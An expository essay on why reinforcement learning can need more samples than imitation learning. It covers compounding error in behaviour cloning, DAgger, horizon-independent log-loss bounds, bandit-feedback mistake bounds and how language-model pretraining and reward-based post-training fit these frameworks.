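# Why reinforcement learning may need more samples than imitation learning

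## The two learning problems and how their samples are counted

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways to train an agent, which is a program or robot that makes a sequence of decisions. An imitation learner copies decisions that an expert has already made. A reinforcement learner makes its own decisions, receives a score for them (the reward), and shifts towards those that scored well. Learning theory compares the two by sample complexity, which is the number of demonstrations or attempts the learner needs to perform within a stated error ε of a target. Reinforcement learning usually needs more samples. Depending on the assumptions, the difference ranges from a modest factor to an exponential one, and under some conditions reinforcement learning needs as few samples as imitation learning, or fewer.

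The comparison matters in practice because developers train large language models by both methods, first on text that people wrote and then on a reward. The theory also applies to robots, games and vehicles.

### Sequential decisions

A driver has to reach an address across an unfamiliar town. At every junction she can turn left, turn right or go straight on. Her current junction is the *state*, her choice is the *action*, and the rule that determines which junction she reaches next is the *transition*. The *reward* might be 1 if she reaches the address within twenty junctions and 0 otherwise. One complete drive is an *episode* or *trajectory*. The number of decisions in it is the *horizon* H, here 20, and the number of options at each decision is A, here 3.

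Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the same thing down as a Markov decision process. The environment draws a first state x₁. At each step h the agent picks an action a_h and collects a reward r_h, and the environment then draws the next state from a distribution that depends only on x_h and a_h. ("Markov" refers to that "only": the state has to contain everything from the past that still matters.) A *policy* π is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. Its performance is the expected total reward of an episode:

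J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

How strict an error of ε is depends on the scale of this total. With a pass-or-fail reward, the total lies between 0 and 1, so ε = 0.05 is a difference of five percentage points in success rate. If each step can earn up to 1, the total can reach H, and the same ε is much stricter. Foster and colleagues use a separate symbol, R, for the range of the total, to distinguish the effect of a longer task from the effect of a larger sum.

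A learner chooses its rule from a limited set called the *policy class* Π, which in practice contains all the behaviours that one neural network can produce with different weights. Theorists usually take Π to be finite and measure its size by log|Π|, because the number of examples that supervised learning (prediction from labelled examples) requires grows with that logarithm. Each example can eliminate a large share of the remaining candidates, so even a huge class shrinks quickly. If our driver always starts from the same spot and nothing in the town is random, a policy can be a list of twenty turns. There are 3²⁰ such lists, about 3.5 billion, but log|Π| is only about 22.

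*Realizability* is the assumption that Π contains the policy the learner is after: the expert's policy in imitation, the best policy in reinforcement learning. A blog post on open problems in the field, *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, contrasts this with agnostic learning, where the learner has only to match the best policy that happens to be in Π, however poor that is. The post also gives the usual success criterion. A learned policy π̂ is *ε-optimal* if

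J(π̂) ≥ max over π in Π of J(π) − ε,

and the learner must achieve this with high probability, say 0.99, since any learner can have bad luck with its data.

Realizability can fail in ordinary ways. The expert may act on something the learner cannot observe, as when a local driver has heard on the radio that the bridge is shut, or the class may be too small. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) mention both in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, and their example of the second is a language model of limited capacity fitted to all the text on the internet.

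### What each learner receives

The imitator gets recordings of drives by an expert who knows the town. Each recording pairs every state on the route with the expert's action there, and none includes rewards. *Behaviour cloning*, the simplest way to use the recordings, treats each pair as a labelled example and fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. But the expert passes only through junctions on sensible routes, so a learner that takes one wrong turn may end up in streets that no recording covers. *Interactive imitation* addresses this by letting the learner drive while the expert names the turn she would have taken at each junction it reaches.

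The reinforcement learner drives without records or a passenger and finds out at the end whether it arrived. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, compare this to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. Each reading measures the signal where you stand, but doesn't show where it is better or even which direction is promising. You also get readings only from places you chose to walk to.

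They also point out an asymmetry between the two kinds of feedback. Anyone can turn a supervised problem into a reinforcement problem by hiding the labels and giving a reward when the error is small, though it is unclear why anyone would, since the new problem is harder. The reverse conversion is generally impossible. Someone who knows the correct turn can score any turn, but knowing only that "left" was wrong still leaves two turns to choose from.

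Three difficulties follow for the reinforcement learner, and it helps to keep them apart because they have different remedies.

In reinforcement learning, the learner gets feedback only on the action it tried. Theorists call this bandit feedback, after slot machines, which show a player the payout only for the lever pulled. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, describe the contrast for language models. In their version of pretraining, the learner receives a prompt and its correct response. In post-training, it receives only the prompt, produces a response, and gets 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. A correct guess therefore tells the learner as much as a label would, but an incorrect one rules out only that response.

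Barto and Dietterich trace the difficulty of the search to the kind of thing the learner is looking for. Someone looking up "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory recognises the entry on sight and stops. A route is the best only in comparison with all the others, so the learner has to drive some of the worse ones to discover that they are worse, and must keep dividing its attempts between what has worked and what it has not tried. If the reward is simply pass or fail and there is no randomness, one successful arrival is enough to identify a best route, but the learner may still have a very large number of routes to search. In *Efficient Interactive Learning*, Swamy (2026) describes an agent descending a tree that forks at every decision, with each fork standing for a robot's motor torque or a language model's token. The number of end points doubles with each step, which is the source of exponential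 lower bounds.

An *outcome reward* is a single score given at the end of an episode, so it doesn't show which steps were good. A drive of twenty turns may fail even though nineteen of them were good. GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models on rewards, divides credit crudely by giving every token in an answer the same amount. As *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) describes it, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's mean, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token of that answer. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each token of a correct answer gets about +1.73 and each token of a wrong one about −0.58. Even the tokens of a mistake that the model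 later corrected get +1.73 if the final answer is right. Averaging out these errors takes many answers, which increases the number of samples needed. A *process reward* eases the problem by scoring each step, provided that somebody can supply those scores.

### Two different targets

Theoretical analyses compare the imitator with its expert and the reinforcement learner with the best available policy. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert can be any policy, even a suboptimal one.

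Suppose the local driver reaches the address 70% of the time and the best policy 95%. With ε = 0.05, an imitator meets its goal by succeeding 65% of the time, while a reinforcement learner must reach 90%. In general, if the expert falls short of the best policy by Δ, an imitator within ε of the expert is only guaranteed to be within Δ + ε of the best policy. More demonstrations reduce ε but not Δ. The two goals therefore coincide only when the expert is near-optimal, with Δ small compared to the tolerated error, so any claim that imitation needs fewer samples should specify the goal those samples are meant to achieve.

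The choice of method often depends on what people can supply. Barto and Dietterich distinguish tasks that people perform easily without being able to explain how, such as reading handwriting, from tasks that hardly anyone performs well but whose results people can score, such as master-level chess or running a national power grid. People can easily provide demonstrations of reading handwriting, but they may only be able to provide scores for running a power grid.

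### What counts as one sample

Papers use "sample" for at least five things.

| Unit | What one of them provides | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstration | The expert's states and actions for a whole episode | An expert who performs the task |
| Expert label | The expert's action in one state, possibly one the learner reached | An expert on call |
| Learner's own episode | The learner's states and actions, plus any reward | The real environment or a simulator |
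| Reward query | One score, for a whole response or for one step | A checker, a trained reward model or a person |
| Token of compute | The processing of one token, with no new outside information | Hardware |

These units do not convert into one another at a fixed rate. A hundred recorded drives contain 2,000 expert labels, but theorists generally count them as a hundred samples because, as Foster and colleagues explain, the steps within one trajectory depend on each other, so longer trajectories need not give a more accurate policy. With an outcome reward, a response of N tokens takes one reward query, but a process reward that checks the response after every token can take N queries. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu therefore count the labelled pretraining examples separately from the later reward queries. A GRPO run over 1,000 prompts with eight answers each uses 8,000 episodes, so a method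 that needs few prompts can still need many attempts.

Where an episode may start also matters. In a simulator, the learner can sometimes return to a state it has already visited and try something else from there, which *An Incomplete Theory for RL* calls a local reset. A learner driving on a real road cannot do this. Two results that both count "episodes" may therefore make quite different assumptions about where the learner can start.

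The two kinds of sample can also differ in price. Suppose a demonstration costs $50 of an expert's time and a simulated attempt costs one cent. A hundred demonstrations would then cost $5,000, while a reinforcement learner that needed a thousand times as many samples would cost $1,000. These prices are invented, but they show that a method can need far more samples and cost only a little more, or even less. Barto and Dietterich make the same argument without numbers, using the example of a robot aircraft, which can practice faster, more safely and more cheaply in simulation than in the air. Without a good simulator, reinforcement learning becomes the more expensive method, because every failed attempt risks an aircraft.

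Sample complexity doesn't measure computation, and a method that needs few samples can still require an impractical amount of it. Rohatgi and colleagues, for example, study imitation without realizability and identify an estimator that makes good statistical use of the demonstrations, but they judge it computationally impractical compared with ordinary training.

### Language models under both descriptions

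Rohatgi and colleagues show how a language model, which writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, fits the scheme above. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. A is the size of the vocabulary and H is the length of the text. Pretraining is behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss, because it adjusts the model to maximise the sum, over all positions in the training text, of the log-probability it gives to the token that came next. The demonstrations are documents, and the expert is whoever wrote them.

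*Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* (2025) also treats next-token prediction as imitation from a fixed data set, but defines the expert as the policy that maximises expected reward. This is a reasonable idealisation of a collection of worked solutions, but a poor one of the open web, whose writers had many purposes and made mistakes. The looser definition of Foster and colleagues fits the web better. Under it, the model imitates human writers as they are, so a perfect imitator would make errors at the same rate they do. Interactive imitation also has a counterpart in language models, *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes and a teacher model scores each of its tokens.

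Training on checked answers is reinforcement learning. It starts from a *base model*, which has only been pretrained. The model attempts a problem, and a program checks the result. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) lists symbolic verifiers for mathematics and unit tests for code as the standard cases, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Where no exact check exists, somebody has to construct a reward. Swamy calls this problem specification and ranks it with exploration as one of the two core obstacles to reinforcement learning.

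There are two ways to describe the checked-answer problem, and the choice affects how to interpret a theorem about it. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) treats each token as an action, with zero reward at every step before the last. *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* treats the entire response as a single action. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and answers of 1,000 tokens, the token-level description has A = 100,000 actions and a horizon of H = 1,000, while the one-step description has A = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses and H = 1. The model and its data are the same in both cases. A bound that doesn't depend on the horizon can therefore still be very large if it grows with the number of actions, because in the one-step description that number grows with the length of the answer.

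Neither description accounts for what the model already knows when the rewards begin. Our driver was new to the town, but a base model has already learned a great deal from text. Its *pass rate* p, the probability that the current policy succeeds in one attempt, may therefore be far higher than that of random typing. A more general notion is *coverage*, which is how much probability the policy that generates the data gives to the behaviour that must be learned. Coverage matters because a learner that produces its own data can only be rewarded for behaviour it sometimes produces.

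## How many demonstrations imitation needs

The number of demonstrations that behaviour cloning needs depends on the horizon and on how the policy class is built. For years the usual answer was that it grows with the square of the horizon, so a task ten times as long needs a hundred times as many demonstrations. The argument goes back to *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), and its central idea, compounding error, is sound. But the quadratic growth can disappear for a network that applies the same weights at every step.

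### Compounding error

Suppose our driver has studied recordings of the local expert and now takes the wrong turn at one in a thousand junctions on the expert's routes. We call this error rate η. Many papers write it as ε and state the result below as H²ε. Each correct turn earns 1, so a perfect drive over H junctions earns H.

If 200 junctions were 200 separate exam questions, an error rate of 0.001 would cost 0.2 points on average. On a drive, the first wrong turn takes the learner off the recorded routes, and in the worst case it gets nothing right from then on. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add up the damage. The first mistake falls at step t with probability η(1 − η)^(t−1), and a learner that is lost from that point forfeits the remaining H − t + 1 points. The expected loss is therefore

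ηH + η(1 − η)(H − 1) + … + η(1 − η)^(H−1) ≤ min{H, H²η}.

With η = 0.001, the sum is about 0.21 for a drive of 20 junctions and about 18.8 for a drive of 200, so making the drive ten times as long makes the loss about ninety times as large.

One factor of H arises because a longer drive has more junctions where the first mistake can happen, and the other because a longer drive leaves more reward to lose after that mistake. If the total reward has range R, then R replaces the second factor. The chance of at least one mistake is at most Hη, and an episode with a mistake loses at most R, so the expected loss is at most RHη.

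This cannot be improved as a statement about error rates. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The program is always given the correct previous item in training but relies on its own last output in use, so a mistake carries over into later predictions. For an error rate of 0.001 and a sequence of 200 items, the formula quoted in the paper gives about 18 mistakes.

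To get from error rates to demonstrations, we need to know how small η becomes after n recordings. Assume for now that the expert and all the candidate policies are deterministic. A candidate with error rate η contradicts the expert somewhere in a recorded drive with probability at least η. It therefore survives n recordings with probability at most (1 − η)^n, or roughly e^(−ηn). With |Π| candidates in play, the chance that any candidate with an error rate above log(|Π|/δ)/n survives is at most δ. Multiplying by RH gives the classical bound, in which π\* is the expert:

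J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ RH · log(|Π|/δ)/n.

When each step can earn up to 1, R equals H, and holding the loss constant takes a number of demonstrations proportional to H².

### DAgger and recoverability

Ross and Bagnell proposed to hand control from the expert to the learner gradually during training. One version of this trains a separate policy for every time step, which Ross and colleagues considered impractical for long tasks. Their own algorithm, DAgger (for Dataset Aggregation), is a form of interactive imitation that trains a single policy:

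1. The expert drives, and the learner trains on the recordings, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The learner drives, and the expert labels the junctions it reaches.
3. The learner adds these labelled junctions to all the earlier ones and trains again on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also make some of the decisions in the early rounds, because an inexperienced learner ends up on streets that a better driver would never see. Ross and colleagues report that giving the learner full control after the first round often works best.

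Since the training data now come from the learner's own drives, η measures its error rate in the places where it actually goes. Suppose the learner takes the first t turns of a drive and the expert takes the rest. With t = 0 it is the expert's drive, and with t = H it is the learner's. Raising t by one gives the learner one more turn, which matters only if the expert would have turned differently. Let μ be the largest loss that one wrong turn can cause when the expert drives afterward. Each of the H increases in t adds at most μ times the chance of a disagreement, so the total loss is at most μHη.

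This μ is the *recoverability parameter*. If the expert can get back on course after a wrong turn and lose only two points, μ is 2. If the wrong turn leads onto a motorway with no exit, μ can be as large as H, and the guarantee is no better than before. Foster and colleagues give DAgger's bound for n episodes as order μH·log|Π|/n. For a drive of 200 junctions with μ = 2, the factor in front of log|Π|/n is 400, compared with 40,000 in the classical bound for behaviour cloning. However, DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training.

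### When the learner cannot generalise

The classical bound comes from one analysis of one algorithm, and a better use of the same recordings might avoid the square. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore asked what the best possible algorithm could achieve. They studied the *tabular* setting, in which the learner treats all states as unrelated and may need a different rule at each time step, so seeing the expert turn left at one junction doesn't help it decide what to do at the next.

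A tabular learner knows the expert's action only in states that appear in its N demonstrations. States that the expert visits often are almost certain to appear, and a missing state is probably rare. If |S| is the number of states, the expected chance of reaching a missing state at a given step is at most of order |S|/N. Using this as the error rate gives behaviour cloning an expected loss of at most order |S|H²/N, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

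Rajaraman and colleagues then proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even if the learner can act for N episodes and query the expert along the way. In a state it has never visited, the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where each action leads, so it has to guess. Their proof uses an environment where wrong guesses are disastrous.

DAgger often beats behaviour cloning in practice, although this lower bound suggests it has no advantage. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, by Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, explains why. The worst-case environment contains a state that gives no reward and that even the expert could never leave, so μ is as large as it can be. The paper shows that when μ is small, interaction reduces the loss to order μ|S|H/N, while a learner with only recordings can still lose |S|H²/N.

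In a town with 100 junctions, drives of 20 turns and μ = 2, losing at most 2 of the 20 points takes about 20,000 recorded drives, or 2,000 drives with the expert in the passenger seat, ignoring constants. A learner with an exact map of the town, meaning it knows all the transitions, can also simulate extra drives through junctions where it has seen the expert's choice. This lowers the loss to order |S|H^(3/2)/N.

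### Counting whole trajectories

A neural network does generalise from one junction to another, and the analysis of such learners changed in 2024, when Foster and colleagues re-examined the classical derivation. They found that each of its two steps is tight for some policy, but no single policy makes both tight.

Suppose two flawed candidates drive routes of 200 junctions, and each is wrong at one junction in a thousand. The first scatters its mistakes, so about 18% of its drives contain one. Fifty recordings will almost certainly expose it, because the chance that it agrees with the expert in all fifty is about 1 in 22,000. The second gets every junction wrong on one drive in a thousand and makes no mistakes on the rest. Fifty recordings will probably not expose it, but very few of its drives go wrong. The classical bound combines the second candidate's low chance of detection with the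 first one's high rate of flawed drives, and no policy has both.

The remedy is to count flawed trajectories instead of flawed steps. Let ρ be the probability that a candidate disagrees with the expert anywhere in an episode. It survives n recordings with probability (1 − ρ)^n, so with high probability every survivor has ρ below log(|Π|/δ)/n. An episode with a disagreement costs at most R. The loss is therefore at most

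R · log(|Π|/δ)/n,

and the separate factor of H is gone.

The recordings show how often a candidate would disagree with the expert on the expert's drives, but the goal is to know how the candidate performs on its own. Both drivers take the same turns and pass the same junctions until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement during a drive is the same whichever of them is driving. Foster and colleagues describe this symmetry as perhaps the most critical step of their proof. In the classical analysis, moving from the expert's states to the learner's adds a factor of H.

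For example, suppose the class contains 2²⁰ policies, roughly a million, and the reward is pass-or-fail, so that R = 1. The natural logarithm of 2²⁰ is about 14. To come within 0.2 of the expert's success rate, the learner needs about 14/0.2 = 70 demonstrations, or about 92 for the guarantee to hold with 99% confidence. Squaring the size of the class, to 2⁴⁰ policies, only doubles the number of demonstrations from about 70 to 140.

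These are upper limits, and the real requirement can be much lower. In the town where every drive starts from the same spot and nothing is random, a single recording is enough to identify the right list of turns out of 3²⁰ possible ones. Similarly, Rajaraman and colleagues observe that after one demonstration, behaviour cloning perfectly solves the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth.

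### Why the logarithmic loss fits

The elimination argument assumes a learner that reproduces every recorded action exactly. Real training, including the pretraining of language models, instead minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the sum of log(1/π(a|x)) over all recorded states x and actions a. Although this loss is summed over individual steps, minimising it selects the policy under which the complete recorded drives are most probable, as *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) explains. The probability of a recorded drive is the product of the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities, and the transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so they don't affect which policy is selected. This method is maximum likelihood estimation, whose statistical properties are well understood.

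Its standard guarantee uses the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions P and Q over trajectories τ,

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))².

The distance is 0 if P and Q are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance between the learner's trajectories and the expert's is at most 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues show that ρ is at most four times this distance, which leads to their main bound:

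J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

In the worked example, the factor of 8 raises the requirement to about 770 demonstrations.

Imperfect training also does less harm with the log loss. If the optimiser stops short of the minimum by an amount κ, the extra loss in reward is of order R·κ, whereas for behaviour cloning that counts errors it can reach RH·κ. Part of this difference arises because Foster and colleagues sum the log loss over the steps of a trajectory but average the error count over them. A language model with an avoidable loss of 0.001 per token accumulates a loss of 1 over 1,000 tokens, at which point the theorem gives no useful bound for a pass-or-fail reward. Long tasks therefore still require very accurate steps, but the theorem shows that the same number of demonstrations can provide that accuracy, partly because longer demonstrations contain more labelled steps.

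### Sharing parameters across steps

log|Π| can still depend on H. If a policy has a separate rule for each time step, the learner must identify H rules, and log|Π| grows in proportion to H. If the policy uses the same parameters at every step, log|Π| need not grow with H. In the table, Π₁ is the set of candidate rules for a single step, and the entries omit constants.

| Total reward | One set of parameters for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
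|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail (R = 1) | log\|Π\|/n | H·log\|Π₁\|/n |
| Up to 1 per step (R = H) | H·log\|Π\|/n | H²·log\|Π₁\|/n |

In the town of 100 junctions with three options at each, if the policy must always do the same thing at the same junction, log|Π| = 100·log 3, or about 110. If it may act differently at each of 20 time steps, log|Π| is about 2,200. With a pass-or-fail reward and a tolerated error of 0.1, the first case needs about 1,100 demonstrations and the second about 22,000. The bottom right entry also explains the H² in the tabular results, where the learner has a separate rule for each step, so the two sets of results agree. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues had already found the same effect for policies that are linear in d known features, where sharing the parameters across steps reduces the loss from order dH²/N to order dH/N.

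A transformer, the network behind most language models, applies the same weights at every token, so it belongs in the middle column. When each step earns a reward, an H remains in that column only because the total reward is larger. The H cancels if the tolerated error is a fixed share of R.

In this column, interaction offers no general advantage. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with only two states, two actions and two candidate policies. When each step can earn a reward of up to 1, every learner, interactive or not, loses at least order H/n on this problem, even though μ is 1 and the expert could therefore recover from any mistake while losing almost no reward.

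### Experts who vary

If the expert does not always act the same way, one disagreement no longer eliminates a candidate policy. Suppose the expert turns left at a junction on 60% of her drives, and a candidate does so on 55%. Either turn is compatible with both, and telling them apart takes on the order of 1/0.05² = 400 observations. Halving the gap between the two rates quadruples the number of observations needed.

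Foster and colleagues' bound for stochastic experts accordingly falls with √n instead of n. Its leading term is of order

√(σ²·log|Π|/n),

where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the reward she goes on to collect. It is zero if she only ever varies between equally good turns, so harmless variety does not slow the rate. For a pass-or-fail reward it is at most 0.25. With the class of 2²⁰ policies and a tolerated error of 0.01, a deterministic expert requires about 1,400 demonstrations, and a stochastic one up to about 35,000, again without constants.

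With rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as H² if the expert is stochastic, even when the policy shares parameters across steps and the learner can query the expert. The growth is still linear in H if no single action changes the expected total reward by much. These results cover experts whose randomness is part of the policy to be copied, not noise in the labels. They do not apply to continuous actions such as steering angles, where Cao and Xie note that log loss can fail even with a deterministic expert.

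### Tests of the horizon result

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on tasks whose length they could vary. The expert in each task was a trained neural network. The imitator started from random weights but had the same architecture, so its policy class could represent the expert. They also scaled the rewards so that the expert earned at most 1 on average, whatever the horizon.

Foster and colleagues varied the horizon H from 50 to 500 in two tasks, each with a deterministic expert. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure learns to walk by controlling its joints. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the agent sees the screen and chooses among nine actions to destroy enemies. With the number of demonstrations held constant, the gap between imitator and expert hardly changed in Walker2d as H grew, and it shrank slightly in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suspect it shrank because longer demonstrations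 contain more data. This is consistent with their theory, which gives only an upper limit on the gap.

In the language task, the gap did widen with H. A small transformer had to complete strings of three kinds of bracket, closing every open bracket in the right order, and earned 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Foster and colleagues think the gap widened because longer strings require a more complex expert, which increases log|Π|. They multiplied together the norms of the expert's weight matrices, a rough proxy for complexity, and found that the product rose with H. In a lane-changing task with obstacles, both the gap and the proxy rose more mildly. The explanation is plausible, but a correlation in two tasks doesn't establish it. If it is right, the Walker2d result may not extend to the many tasks that require more skill as they get longer, since walking for 500 steps takes no more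 skill than walking for 50.

The experiments also don't show that the log loss was responsible. Training with squared error worked about as well in Walker2d and the lane-changing task. In Walker2d, this may be because the policy's actions followed a bell curve, which makes the two losses nearly the same.

### Where interaction still helps

These comparisons all count episodes, but *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts expert labels. In its variant of DAgger, the learner drives, the expert labels one randomly chosen state from the drive, and the learner updates immediately. After N labels, the loss is of order μH·log|Π|/N. N labels would make up only N/H recorded drives, for which the log-loss bound gives RH·log|Π|/N. Under these guarantees, interaction is therefore better if an interactive label costs less than R/μ times as much as a recorded one. On the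 drive of 200 junctions with μ = 2, R/μ is 100.

Li and Zhang tested an interactive learner on four simulated control tasks with a horizon of 1,000. On several tasks, it matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. This doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' result, because they count an episode the same whether the expert labels one state in it or all of them.

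Foster and colleagues describe two further cases, which they acknowledge are somewhat contrived. In one, the expert's first move follows a very complicated random pattern, but the right second move is easy to learn. An imitator with only recordings has to learn the pattern, while an interactive learner can get the first move wrong and learn how to correct for it in a few episodes. In the other, the environment contains a state that reveals which policy the expert follows. The expert never goes there, so no recording includes it, and DAgger doesn't search for it. A learner that deliberately searches for it needs only a few episodes.

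The more practical worry is that realizability, which every bound so far assumes, may not hold. If even the best candidate in Π errs at a rate of α per step, behaviour cloning that counts errors can suffer an additional loss of order RH·α, and more demonstrations will not remove it. Interaction does not automatically solve this problem. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) proves that a learner restricted to policies from Π cannot, in general, guarantee a small average shortfall over the rounds of training. The paper gets around this by letting the learner mix several policies. For next-token prediction, Rohatgi and colleagues show that the demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the amplification of errors. Changes to the training method can reduce the amplification, but they prove a limit on how much any computationally efficient algorithm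 can reduce it.

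## The cost of feedback only on the action tried

A demonstration shows the learner the expert's action, whereas a reinforcement learner has to find a good action by trying, and it observes only how well the action it chose did. We can isolate the effect of this limited feedback by first considering tasks that consist of a single decision (H = 1), where there are no sequences to search and no earlier steps that could have affected the outcome.

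Suppose a question has 100,000 possible answers and exactly one is right. A learner shown the label knows the answer after one example. A learner told only whether each guess is right or wrong needs about 50,000 guesses on average, even if it never repeats one, because the right answer is equally likely to come anywhere in the order it tries them. A cleverer order doesn't help, since nothing distinguishes one untried answer from another. *Bandit Multiclass Linear Classification* (Beygelzimer, Pál et al., 2019) uses this argument for its simplest lower bound. If an input's label is drawn uniformly at random from A possible labels and the input comes up A times, any learner makes at least (A − 1)/2 mistakes on average.

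### Learning across situations

Most learners meet many different inputs and can generalise between them. In *Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction*, Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari (2008) give the example of a website that shows a user an advertisement and observes whether the user clicks, but not whether another advertisement would have done better. Generalising reduces the number of mistakes under both kinds of feedback, but in the worst case a learner with feedback only on the action tried still makes about A times as many.

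The factor comes from how many candidate policies each mistake eliminates. Suppose some policy in the class Π is always right, and the learner gives whichever answer gets the most votes from the surviving candidates. With labels, each mistake eliminates at least half of the candidates, because the right answer lost the vote and so had at most half of it. The learner therefore makes at most log₂|Π| mistakes. Without labels, a mistake eliminates only the candidates that voted for the wrong answer. With A actions, this largest group is at least 1/A of the survivors, so the learner makes at most A·ln|Π| mistakes. For 2²⁰ candidates and ten actions, the limits are 20 mistakes with labels and 138 without.

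The same factor appears in linear classification. Each input is a vector x of length at most 1, and the learner keeps one weight vector for each action. The learner scores each action by the inner product of its weights with x and picks the action with the highest score. The *margin* γ is the smallest amount by which the right action outscores the others under the best weights, scaled so that all the weights together have length 1.

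With labels, the classical method is the Perceptron. It starts with all weights at zero and changes them only after a mistake, when it adds x to the weights of the right action and subtracts x from those of the action it picked. Each update raises the inner product between the learner's weights and the best weights, which have length 1, by at least γ, so after M mistakes the inner product is at least γM. The learner's weights then have length at most √(2M), so the inner product is also at most √(2M). Therefore γM ≤ √(2M), which gives M ≤ 2/γ². With a margin of 0.1, the Perceptron makes at most 200 mistakes, however many inputs and actions there are.

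Without labels, the learner doesn't know which action's weights to raise after a wrong guess. Kakade and colleagues' algorithm, the Banditron, gets around this with occasional random guesses. In each round, it does the following:

1. It finds the action with the highest score.
2. It picks that action with probability 1 − g, and otherwise picks at random from all A actions.
3. It subtracts x from the weights of the highest-scoring action.
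4. If the action it picked was right, it adds x/P to that action's weights, where P is the probability with which it picked that action.

Dividing by P makes the average update equal to the Perceptron's. Suppose there are ten actions, g is 0.1, and the right action doesn't have the highest score. The learner then picks the right action once in a hundred such rounds and adds 100 times x, which averages out to x per round. But the average squared length of the update is about 100, compared with at most 2 for the Perceptron, so the weights are much noisier.

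A smaller g makes the updates noisier, while a larger g uses more rounds for random guesses. Over T rounds, the random guesses cause up to gT mistakes, and the noise adds on the order of A/(gγ²) more. The best choice of g gives on the order of √(AT)/γ mistakes. This number keeps growing with the number of rounds, unlike the Perceptron's limit. In one of Kakade and colleagues' experiments, which involved sorting 673,768 news articles into four categories, the Banditron finished with an error rate of 16.3% and the Perceptron with 5.3%. The Banditron guessed at random in 5% of rounds (g = 0.05), and a random guess among four categories is wrong three times in four, so these guesses explain at most four of the eleven percentage points between the two, and the rest must come from slower learning.

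Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, proved that the number of mistakes need not grow with T. For any policy class that contains a perfect policy, telling the learner only whether its guess was right, instead of showing it the correct label, multiplies the achievable number of mistakes by at most 8A·log A, and for some classes by at least (A − 1)/2. In linear classification with margin γ, the learner then makes on the order of A/γ² mistakes, up to a logarithmic factor, compared with 1/γ² when it sees the labels. With γ = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens as the actions, that is roughly ten million mistakes compared with a hundred.

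Their algorithm requires too much computation to be practical. A wrong guess rules out one label, but Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find linear weights that agree with a mixture of known and ruled-out labels. They give an efficient algorithm that achieves A/γ², but only if a single flat boundary separates each category from all the others combined.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu removed this restriction in 2026 with a simple form of policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO. In one version, their learner answers from its current policy and, if the answer is wrong, makes one more guess uniformly at random. It updates only after a correct guess, which provides the same information as a label. A random guess is right once in A tries on average, which accounts for the factor of A.

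### The number of plausible alternatives

A learner that makes at most M mistakes in total has an average error rate of at most M/n over n rounds, so about M/ε rounds bring the average down to ε. Given the mistake counts above, linear classification takes of order 1/(γ²ε) examples when the learner sees the correct labels, and A/(γ²ε) when it gets feedback only on the action it tried.

The factor A is a worst case, because a policy class may already exclude most actions in most situations. For classes that contain a perfect policy, *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) replaces A with a measure of the class. Roughly, for each situation, the measure counts the wrong actions that the learner still couldn't rule out if it knew the right action everywhere else, then adds up these counts. The number of attempts needed is this sum divided by ε, up to logarithmic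 factors.

Suppose there are 100 situations and 1,000 actions. The class leaves two possible actions in 90 of the situations and all 1,000 in the other ten, and the right action in one situation reveals nothing about the others. A learner told only whether its guess was right may need 90·1 + 10·999 = 10,080 guesses to identify the right action in every situation. With labels, it needs 100, one for each situation. Feedback on the guess alone therefore raises the number by a factor of about 100, although there are 1,000 actions.

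Hanneke and colleagues' algorithm, ListCascade, exploits this by narrowing the options in stages. It starts by guessing among all A actions and uses the correct guesses to learn a rule that shortlists about half of the actions for each input. It then guesses only within the shortlist, learns a shorter one, and continues until one action is left. Each stage needs fewer guesses per revealed label than the one before, because a random guess from a shorter list is more often right.

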